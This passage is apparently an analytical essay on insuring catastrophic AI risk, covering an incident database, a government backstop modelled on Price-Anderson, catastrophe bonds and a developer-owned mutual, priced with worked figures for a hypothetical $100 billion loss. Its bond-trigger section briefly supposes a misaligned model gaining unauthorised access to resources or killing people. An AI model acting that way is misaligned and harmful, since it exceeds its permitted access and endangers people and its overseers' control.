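*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for CSIS, a Washington research centre, makes four recommendations to the US government, including a database of AI incidents that would give insurers figures for frequency and severity. Insurers would need to convert the database's counts into events per year for a given amount of use. This could work well for common failures, such as an agent that issues refunds by mistake. The database would probably contain no examples of an event with an average frequency of 1 in 2,000 per year, though records of near misses might improve the estimate of what a misaligned model could do.

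Allen also recommends a government backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. The idea of a government backstop for AI is at least two years older. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argued that governments had acted as insurers of last resort when private insurance failed, as with terrorism and nuclear accidents.

Under Price-Anderson, according to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million in damages from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The table applies the same amounts to the invented event.

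| Who pays | Share of the $100 billion loss | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million |
| AI developers collectively | $13 billion | $6.5 million |
| Government | $86.5 billion | $43 million |

The government would carry 86.5% of the expected loss. It needs only a threshold to promise this, but to charge developers a fair fee it also needs the annual probability that losses will exceed $13.5 billion, which for this model is the same 0.05%. Charging nothing would give the developer a subsidy worth about $43 million a year and less reason to make the model safer. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has encouraged this kind of carelessness, while Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income.

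### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. The investors put the full amount into a trust and receive a yearly payment, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, which covers the expected loss plus another four to six times that amount.

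If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.5% of the loss from the hypothetical event. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than 5% of that loss.

The price depends on the annual probability that the bond's trigger will occur. The assumed 2% is 40 times the invented model's 0.05%. At 0.05%, the same formula would give a coupon of only $2.5 million to $3.5 million on a $1 billion bond. Investors might well refuse to tie up $1 billion for so little, especially because a serious AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. A three-year bond would also last longer than the model is in use, so investors would need a probability for every model the developer might run in each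 of those years.

The probability also depends on what triggers the payout. The trigger could be a court judgment, total losses across the industry, or a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources. A misaligned model might gain that access without killing anyone, or kill people without gaining it. To use the 0.05% for such a bond, an assessor would need to estimate how often the trigger and the disaster would happen together.

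AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also refuse because they did not understand the product. Even a successful sale would not reveal the probability. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus 10% as compensation for taking the risk, or an expected loss of 4% plus 8% as compensation.

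### Insurance owned by the developers

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together, as nuclear operators own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members would pay according to their risk and would have a reason to inspect each other, because one member's disaster would cost them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would require the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks and would encourage them to form a mutual to do so. It would bar them from using captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because the largest firms would then insure themselves.

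A mutual would need to estimate each member's probability of causing a covered loss in the policy year to divide the cost fairly. It would also need to estimate the chance of several members having disasters in the same year. Five developers are too few to spread a large risk, and if they trained their models in similar ways, all five might have the same problem. The main benefit would come from the inspections and shared research, which a mutual could start with only a rough ranking of its members by risk.

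None of these arrangements could pay a claim after human extinction, so an insurer's expected payout for that outcome is zero. A premium based on expected payouts would therefore not rise, however likely extinction became. Trout and colleagues suggest insuring smaller disasters that share causes with extinction, so that developers would have to pay more if they took dangerous shortcuts that could lead to either. That would work only for dangers that tend to cause a smaller disaster first.
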